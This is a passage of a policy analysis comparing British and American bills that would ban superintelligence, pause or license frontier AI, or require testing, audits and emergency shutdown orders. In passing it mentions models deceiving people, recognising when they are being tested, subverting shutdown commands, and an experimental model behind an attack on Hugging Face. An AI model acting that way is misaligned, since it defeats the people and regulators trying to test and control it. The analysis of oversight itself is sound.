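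The draft has no exemption for security research, in which defenders often need to break into a system to find out how to protect it. It could also discourage some safety testing. A developer that wants to show that its model can't carry out cyberattacks may train a copy on such attacks and see whether it still fails, but that training would be designed to improve a listed skill. Parliament could solve the problem by letting approved laboratories do such work under supervision. That would bring back licensing for a narrow purpose, and someone would have to judge whether the laboratories could contain their models.

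### Acting alone

The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, debated a moratorium on superintelligence months before Sobel introduced his bill. On January 29, 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, with support from ControlAI, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records that he compared the idea to British rules on embryo research. He said the Warnock committee had proposed limiting experiments on human embryos to 14 days when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. In his view, the early decision set a global standard and later helped British research.

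This is a good precedent for legislating before a technology exists. It's less helpful as a model for this bill, because a 14-day limit is easy to check, while it's very difficult to tell whether an AI system could neutralize the state.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, considered a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. She wanted AI developers to be required to tell the government about their research. Lord Tarassenko, an independent member, had spoken to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested consulting on a law that would require companies to submit their models for testing, as submission was still voluntary. The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope", though he accepted that a moratorium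 would be hard to enforce.

Another Conservative, Lord Markham, objected to Britain or its allies stopping alone. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), he argued that superintelligence needs fewer resources than nuclear weapons and is easier to hide, so North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first. His examples are weak because frontier data centers are expensive and hard to hide. The objection is much stronger if the competitors are the United States and China.

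The bill's limited reach makes this problem worse. An offense occurs only if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organizational work takes place in Britain. The law could apply to London-based Google DeepMind even if the company trained its models abroad. But Google could move the work to California, and Britain would then lose jobs and influence without preventing the project.

ControlAI's Miotti told reporters that a national ban would not stop another country from developing superintelligence and that only international agreements could, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. He wants to start with agreements between pairs of countries. Sobel, arguing for the bill in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, concedes that it may not produce an international agreement by itself but hopes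 that it will force the government to confront the threat.

The draft would make ministers pursue such an agreement. They would have to convene or co-host an international ministerial meeting at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament on their efforts. They would also have to plan for another country building a superintelligence, and rehearse those plans every six months. These duties would be useful even if Britain had no frontier developers. Ministers could perform them without a domestic ban, but Britain might more easily persuade other governments to accept restrictions it had already imposed on itself.

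### The government's position and the bill's prospects

The Labour government had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. On January 26, according to Westminster Brief, a member of the Lords complained that 18 months later the government had published neither a bill nor the promised consultation. The minister replied that existing regulators already covered most AI systems. On February 3, another government spokesman, Lord Leong, said that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026) quotes his promise to legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation.

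The government refused to back Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it, saying a ban was not the "right approach". Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, adds that the government was considering narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 members of both chambers of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists signers from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others.

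The government also rejected proposals to amend a cybersecurity bill so that ministers could shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The Cabinet Office said that Britain can't "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This argument holds for systems hosted abroad but is weaker for dangerous systems running in British data centers.

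The bill is very unlikely to become law without government support. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government propose a law in a short speech. Such bills usually come up for debate on a few Fridays a year, behind others that have priority. If time runs out before a bill is debated, a single objection can stop it from moving forward.

The Commons scheduled the next stage, the second reading, for Friday, November 13. On November 18, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, a Welsh MP, would lead the debate. The word "first" in the headline suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill on the 13th.

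By the end of November, Burnham had accepted much of Sobel's description of the danger. He told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

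Burnham responded with a plan to seek an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

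His plan would let developers continue while outsiders examined their evidence of control, whereas Sobel's bill would stop them however good that evidence was. The institute's letter makes his approach hard to apply to superintelligence, because independent experts can't confirm that safeguards will work when nobody has reliable evidence either way. Burnham has not said whether a developer should have to stop in that case.

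## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress

Two weeks after Sobel introduced his bill in London, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in Washington. Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a House version (H.R. 10538) a day later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

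The American bill, like the British one, would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It would also set up a licensing system for other advanced AI, in which developers could get a license by producing evidence.

The sponsors cite the summer's breaches and the companies' own promises. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and accuses all three of taking no meaningful steps to honor them. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August. But OpenAI chose for itself when to pause and resume, whereas the bill would give that decision to a government department.

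The bill has three main layers:

| Layer | Systems covered | Does evidence of control help? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Superintelligence | No | If Congress repeals it |
| Pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | No | When a new department has its staff and rules |
| Authorization | The same systems, after the pause | Yes, if the department accepts it | If Congress repeals it |

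### Two definitions of superintelligence

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' release of September 23, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, counts overthrowing the federal government as disempowerment.

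The first definition was originally broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary of their plan, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A general-purpose chatbot arguably does that already. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, a statement a prosecutor could have cited in court under the September 3 wording.

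The version Sanders introduced is narrower, but its threshold is still lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. It would also outlaw AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people on most tasks.

Ganglani (2026) writes in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a blog post that relies partly on his own benchmark data, that no current model meets the definition. He argues that the best language models still fail at tasks a competent intern could do. That may be true, but a model can fail at many such tasks and still outperform people at most tasks. Whether a model meets the definition also depends on which tasks count and which people it has to outperform. A model might outperform an average adult at most desk work years before it outperformed the best specialist in each field. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and the first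 definition would invite that challenge unless the law specified how to measure human performance.

The bill's second definition of superintelligence closely resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty lets inspectors establish a violation by measuring compute, but the bill uses its compute figure only to define advanced AI. To convict someone of building a superintelligence under this definition, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the system could overpower humanity. Developers would therefore bear the burden of proof for less dangerous systems but not for the most dangerous ones, where it would fall on the state.

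Neither definition mentions control, although the sponsors focus on it when they talk about the bill. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off. Under the first definition, a system that obeyed every order would still be illegal if it was better than people at most tasks. A less capable system that ignored orders would not be a superintelligence, so another part of the bill would have to cover it.

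### Abilities that count as precursors

The bill uses a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with these characteristics. Casar told reporters that the bill bans such systems, and he said in the sponsors' release that it would "immediately halt" AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* refers only to restrictions on certain systems.

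If Casar is right, this provision would affect existing products more than the definition of superintelligence would. Some models have already deceived people, and almost any model that writes well has the capacity to, even if it rarely does so. Self-modification is just as hard to define. Ganglani points out that software that automatically tunes a model's training settings is a weak form of it, and developers have used such software for years.

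The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Developers can train a model to refuse to hack, but the model keeps the skill, which comes largely from being good at programming. Most developers could comply if the department counted refusals and monitoring as removal. If it required them to eliminate the ability itself, they might have to scrap the model or make it much worse at programming.

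### A threshold at the scale of 2023

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many, so the bill would cover models trained on as much computation as the one OpenAI was selling in 2023. A company with 100,000 H100 chips could pass the threshold in a little over a day.

The European Union sets its threshold at the same number, but a developer that crosses it can continue if it follows the rules. The American bill would require the developer to stop. In the United States, a threshold that is too low would therefore halt projects that pose little danger, rather than just waste a regulator's time as it would in Europe.

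Casar stresses that the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide adds that it wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The effect on updates is less clear. Developers often train a finished model further to correct a fault. If the pause covered that work, a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in its product might be unable to fix it. An exception for safety repairs would solve this, but it would give companies a reason to describe ordinary improvements as repairs.

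As training became more efficient, the government would have to keep lowering the figure to cover equally capable models. Each reduction would bring in smaller companies that would find it harder to wait for a federal decision.

### How long the pause would last

The pause would start immediately and end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Nobody knows how long that would take, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau offers a comparison. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. It had no director until January 2012 because Senate Republicans refused to confirm one, and it issued its central rule on mortgages in January 2013. On that schedule, the AI pause would last two and a half years.

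A president who opposed the pause could also end it early by quickly filling the department with people who shared that view and having them issue lenient rules. The Senate would have to confirm the new secretary, but a friendly majority would probably do so. President Trump, who opposes mandatory licensing, would have a strong motive to try this.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely. This pause depends on an administrative condition instead. It could end before anyone knew how to control advanced AI, or continue for months after researchers had worked it out because the Senate was slow to confirm a nominee. The pause makes more sense as a way to prevent a rush of new models before the rules are in place than as a test of whether the technology is ready.

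### What a developer would have to show

After the pause, the burden of proof would fall on developers. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A model would therefore stay off the market if the department did nothing, whereas in Europe a model goes on sale unless the Commission acts.

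A company that wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no model to test when it submits its plan. It could instead describe how it will seal the training environment, who can stop the run, and how its previous model behaved under similar training. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September contain much the same material. When the company applies for final approval, it can add tests of the model itself, though testing is difficult when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

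The department would decide what evidence is good enough. An advisory board of AI experts would give it independent scientific advice but would not have a vote. The sponsors state the goal as "safe and secure" development and leave the department to turn that into rules. The department might set a strict standard, something like the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested, a 1 in 100,000 chance of widespread loss of control. No developer could currently show that its most capable models meet that limit, so licensing would work like a ban. The department might instead accept a list of completed tests, and nearly every application would succeed. The bill permits either approach, so voters would not know which one they had been promised until the department issued its rules.

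A company could normally challenge the department's refusal of its application in court. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions, unless Congress has barred review of that kind of decision. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess an agency's scientific predictions, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, they no longer have to defer to its interpretation of an ambiguous law. A court might therefore accept the department's tests as sound but reject its interpretation of "most domains".

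The approval process may leave a gap between training and release. The experimental OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for public release, so a requirement for approval before public deployment would not have applied to it. The department's duty to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" could cover internal use. So could the plan that developers submit in advance, if the rules require developers to describe how staff will use the model.

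The licensing system also fits awkwardly with the prohibition. A developer with an approved plan might find at the end of training that its model outperformed people at most tasks. Nobody may legally own such a model, so the department would supervise its destruction. The approved plan would help the developer argue that it hadn't been reckless. But with so much money at stake, developers would have a strong reason not to test their best models against people too thoroughly, so the department would need to run those comparisons itself.

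### Penalties and the comparison with nuclear weapons

The department could inspect powerful models and order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. A company that broke the law could lose its authorization, and the government could seize property connected to the violation, including intellectual property. Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations.

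The sponsors also want what they call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A company might treat a European fine as a cost, but not its own dissolution. Courts might be very reluctant to dissolve a company as large as Google, whose search engine and email service have little to do with the offense. The threat is more believable against a company that only develops AI.

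Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is roughly right for one federal offense, helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program, which carries up to 20 years. But under the main law, the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life, so even the minimum sentence exceeds the AI bill's maximum.

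The AI bill is stricter in another respect, because it punishes recklessness as well as knowing violations. Few people could build an atomic bomb without realizing it, but an AI developer might well train a model that turned out to be more capable than expected. A law that punished only knowing violations would therefore miss the most likely route to superintelligence. However, juries would have to decide how much risk a reasonable developer takes, and experts disagree about that.

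The bill's structure also resembles nuclear law. It would forbid superintelligence and license advanced AI, much as the Atomic Energy Act forbids private citizens to make bombs but lets them run reactors under license. A nuclear regulator can tell from an application which rules apply, because a power reactor's fuel isn't enriched enough for the reactor to turn into a bomb. An advanced model, however, could become a superintelligence during training, before anyone had measured what it could do, so an AI regulator may not know which rules apply until afterward.

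### Lost benefits, foreign rivals and a powerful department

When the sponsors announced the bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar also expects medical breakthroughs from AI and thinks they can continue under the bill.

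Each of them is right about some systems. Narrow tools like AlphaFold would be far below the threshold. Medical research that depends on better general-purpose models would have to wait for the pause to end, and research that needed a system better than people at most tasks would be permanently illegal in the United States. Castro's objection is strongest if the important discoveries will come from that last group, but nobody knows yet whether they will.

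Other critics worry about China. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was far ahead. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on such agreements and make export controls part of the same policy. In the Grabien excerpt, Casar points to Cold War agreements.

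Most of those agreements limited both sides at once, so they are weak support for stopping first. President Nixon set a better precedent in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. An international convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Nixon could accept that risk because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If superintelligence would be as decisive as both Trump and the sponsors believe, the United States would have no such fallback.

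The problem is more serious because the American lead over China is short. Scher and colleagues put it at about six months, so a pause as long as the consumer bureau's first year would use it up by the halfway point. Controls on chip exports might slow Chinese companies, and spies couldn't steal models that American companies hadn't trained. Still, the pause would be much easier to defend if China had agreed to one. Sanders seems to accept this in part, since he urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on limits that include a ban on superintelligence.

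The bill would also concentrate power in a single cabinet department, which would write the rules, grant charters, inspect models and order shutdowns. The president can normally dismiss the head of a cabinet department at will, so a president could use this one to favor friendly companies or to threaten a company that had criticized the government. ControlAI's proposal for an independent commission with members from both parties would reduce this danger, but would also make the regulator slower and harder for voters to hold accountable.

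The sponsors answer that power is already concentrated among a few chief executives whom nobody elected. Sanders objects to letting a "handful of Big Tech CEOs" write their own rules. That is a good argument for public authority over AI, but it doesn't explain why a department under the president's direct control should hold that authority. The advisory board would help only if its advice were public, so that people could see when the department ignored it.

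The ban might not cover a project run by the federal government. According to the sponsors' summary, it applies to any "person or entity", and American courts generally presume that "person" in a law excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. A ban meant to stop the Pentagon from building a superintelligence should therefore name federal agencies explicitly. The British draft covers the armed forces and intelligence services.

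### Supporters and prospects

Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that companies shouldn't gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These employees have inside knowledge of the technology, but a few signatures don't show what most of their colleagues think.

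Some organizations that share the sponsors' fears have not endorsed the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wants "a more measured approach" and an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

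The public may be more open to a ban than Congress is. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% of American adults wanted work on superhuman AI either banned or suspended until the technology is proven safe. But that figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a delay, and it doesn't show how many would still agree if Chinese companies took the lead.

The bill went to committee, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. Whatever the balance of seats after the November 2026 elections, most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, vetoed the bill, overriding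 him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The bill could have an earlier effect on the debate over AI policy. Possible 2028 presidential candidates have been publishing AI plans, and Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced his the day before Sanders introduced the bill. Ganglani expects the proposed ban to make milder rules look like a reasonable compromise. Some members of both parties want such rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, ten House Republicans and Democrats asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills.

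In December, Sanders called for treating AI as a national emergency. Only a president can formally declare one. A declaration would give the president powers that Congress has already granted in other laws, though the power to block transactions applies only to threats that come largely from abroad. The declaration would not enact Sanders's bill, and a permanent ban on superintelligence or a department to license advanced AI would still need an act of Congress.

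## Bills in Congress for testing, audits and shutdown switches

Three other bills before the same Congress would leave superintelligence legal. One would require developers to submit their models to a government testing program, another would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors, and the third would require companies to be able to switch their models off. Each has Republican and Democratic sponsors.

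| Bill | What the developer must do | Who examines it | Does a bad result stop a release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Join a testing program and hand over code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy | No | At least $1 million a day |
| Frontier Act (H.R. 9925) | Publish and follow a safety framework; the largest must also hire a licensed assessor | Private assessors, with licenses from the Commerce Department | Only if the danger is imminent | Up to $10 million a day, or 10 years in prison, for defying an order |
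| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Keep the ability to shut a model down, and report incidents | Department of Homeland Security | Only after an incident outside testing | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |

### Tests without a pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the ban bill's threshold. Developers would have to take part in the program and give the department whatever the tests require, which may include the model's code, training data and weights. These duties would begin when a developer takes steps to start the training run.

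Section 4(b) forbids developers from releasing a covered system unless they have met those duties. The bill gives nobody the power to approve or refuse a model, although the headline of Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) calls this approval. A model has to undergo the tests, but they have no pass or fail result. The department would send the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, and the developer could release the model anyway. The bill also doesn't require the tests to finish before release, so a developer that had joined the program and answered every request could probably release its model while the department was still testing it.

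The department would look for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control. The bill defines loss of control even more broadly than the European definition does, covering any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that replies in French after its operator has told it to use English would qualify. This breadth does little harm while the result has no consequences, but a later licensing law that copied the definition would be unworkable.

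*Review* (2025), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, objects that the bill gives the department no formal power to oversee developers but regulates them in practice, because they must hand over information or pay the fine. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. Another weakness is that the bill lets the department demand model weights without setting rules for guarding them, which would give foreign spies one more place to steal them from.

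One reply, suggested by the bill's stated purpose, is that Congress needs test results before it can write sensible rules. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification and licensing. That is a reasonable plan for the first year. But the program would last seven years, and unless Congress acted on the recommendations, a developer could at any point in that time release a model that had just broken out of the department's test environment.

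Under the bill, the department would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", but this would only produce a list of options. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, so a takeover of AI companies would probably need a new law. The Constitution would also require the government to compensate the owners. Nationalization would still leave the problem of control unsolved, because the government would become the developer and someone else would have to judge its evidence of control.

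Unlike this bill, one from nine months earlier would have set a standard that models had to meet. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. Developers would have run tests that the office designed and sent it the results. The office could then have forbidden the release of a model with insufficient safeguards, and anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years.

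However, the office could consider only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the bill expressly barred it from requiring tests for anything else. A model that deceived its developer could therefore have passed if it didn't help with weapons or hacking. The restriction made the pass mark easier to set, because the office would have measured how well a person could create such a threat without the model, and then how much the model added. Loss of control has no similar baseline, because the risk doesn't exist without the model. Romney's bill expired two weeks after he introduced it, when that Congress ended.

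### Licensed assessors

The Frontier Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, opened for comment in June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that they turned that part into a bill the following month.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers more duties as they grow. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A developer with more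 than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an "independent verification organization" as well.

This assessor would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which an audit of the company's promises can't establish. It would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, examine internal use as well as public release, and report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months.

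The assessor would apply a legal standard that no other American bill discussed so far contains. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This standard could permit a great deal of risk. American agencies commonly value preventing a death at about $13 million when weighing new rules. At that value, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion. If an assessor compared only averages, a model with expected benefits of $500 billion could carry a 1 in 9,000 chance of killing everyone in the country and still meet the standard. That is 11 times the limit Wasil and colleagues suggested for widespread loss of control. An assessor could adopt a stricter method, but the bill doesn't require one.

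The case for private assessors is that AI changes faster than legislation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, prefers licensing assessors to writing technical standards into law, partly because assessors have more expertise and capacity than the government. The danger is that each company would choose its own assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage bonds they rated, and gave top ratings to many bonds that failed.

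The bill has some defenses against this. An assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it loses its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. But losing a license is a mild punishment after a catastrophe, and victims could sue the assessor only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct. The trade group NetChoice raised a different concern, saying the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

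A larger weakness is that no provision clearly requires a company to fix a serious fault that an assessor finds. The company would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor would then give its opinion of the answer. The company could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to answer. It would also break the law if it ignored the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set for safety frameworks, but if the fault fell outside those requirements, it could publish the bad assessment and carry on.

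Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### Emergency orders

An assessor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order would also cover altered versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its output, so a company could not copy the model's abilities into a replacement.

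If the secretary issues a provisional order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. To renew the final order, the secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The burden of proof therefore falls on the government, whereas the ban bill's licensing system puts it on the developer. That burden is fairly light because the secretary or an officer the secretary chooses would run the hearing, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. But if nobody can tell whether a model is under control, the secretary may lack adequate evidence, and the developer could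 then continue.

The secretary could also issue an order only if the danger amounted to a catastrophic risk, which the bill, like California's SB 53, sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold, so it would probably not have justified an order. OpenAI would probably still have had to report it, because the Frontier Act counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, while California's law counts it only if it causes death or injury.

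It would be harder for a president to use a narrow power to punish a company for political reasons, and the power's limits might help it survive in court. Section 8 would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the White House had already restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. Under the Frontier Act, an official who wanted to restrict a model on that ground would have to give written reasons and defend them.

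The bill's coverage would shrink over time. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, then in a little over two years a developer could use 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today, and neither the assessments nor the emergency orders would apply to it. Hawley's bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

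### Replacing state law

The Frontier Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on the same subjects (preemption). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law as the laws the Act is meant to block. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

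The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. A developer sells the same model in every state, so having three governments check its safety framework would triple the paperwork without making the model safer. The bill also goes further than the state laws it would replace by letting an official suspend a model's development, which none of them allows.

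The timing is harder to defend, because developers might have fewer duties for some months than they have now. Preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but companies would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have six months to set up a system for incident reports. Assessors would come later still, because the department would have six months to write the licensing rules, and a company would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. Congress could easily prevent this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

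The June draft would have suspended state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft's own rules for developers would also have expired after three years. The July bill has no expiry date, which gives the federal rules time to work but would prevent states from replacing them if they prove weak.

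Section 9 seems to leave states some room to legislate. It covers disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting and state approvals required before training or release. A state law requiring a shutdown switch, or banning superintelligence altogether, doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. States that lost their transparency laws might therefore turn to stricter ones.

### The Senate's duty of care

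In September 2026, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a Senate AI safety bill with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The text was not public when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the terms four days later, relying on a Reuters report that cited aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks.

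Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

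The draft was stronger than the Frontier Act in this respect because it would make the developer produce evidence on request. But the evidence would concern the developer's conduct, and a company can take every reasonable step and still build a model it can't control. Courts also often judge what is reasonable by what others in the same business do, so if every AI company monitored its models poorly, poor monitoring might look reasonable. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz described his concern as biological and nuclear threats, which would leave out loss of control.

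The senators went home to campaign without advancing a comprehensive package. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own outline on October 7. Auditors would have to confirm that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model, and the safeguards would address loss of human control. That comes closer to a demonstration of control than anything in the three bills, though the outline has no legal text. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a libertarian assessment, favors relying on the federal standards agency because its guidance is usually voluntary. Audits before release, however, would make that guidance binding in practice.

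### The AI Kill Switch Act

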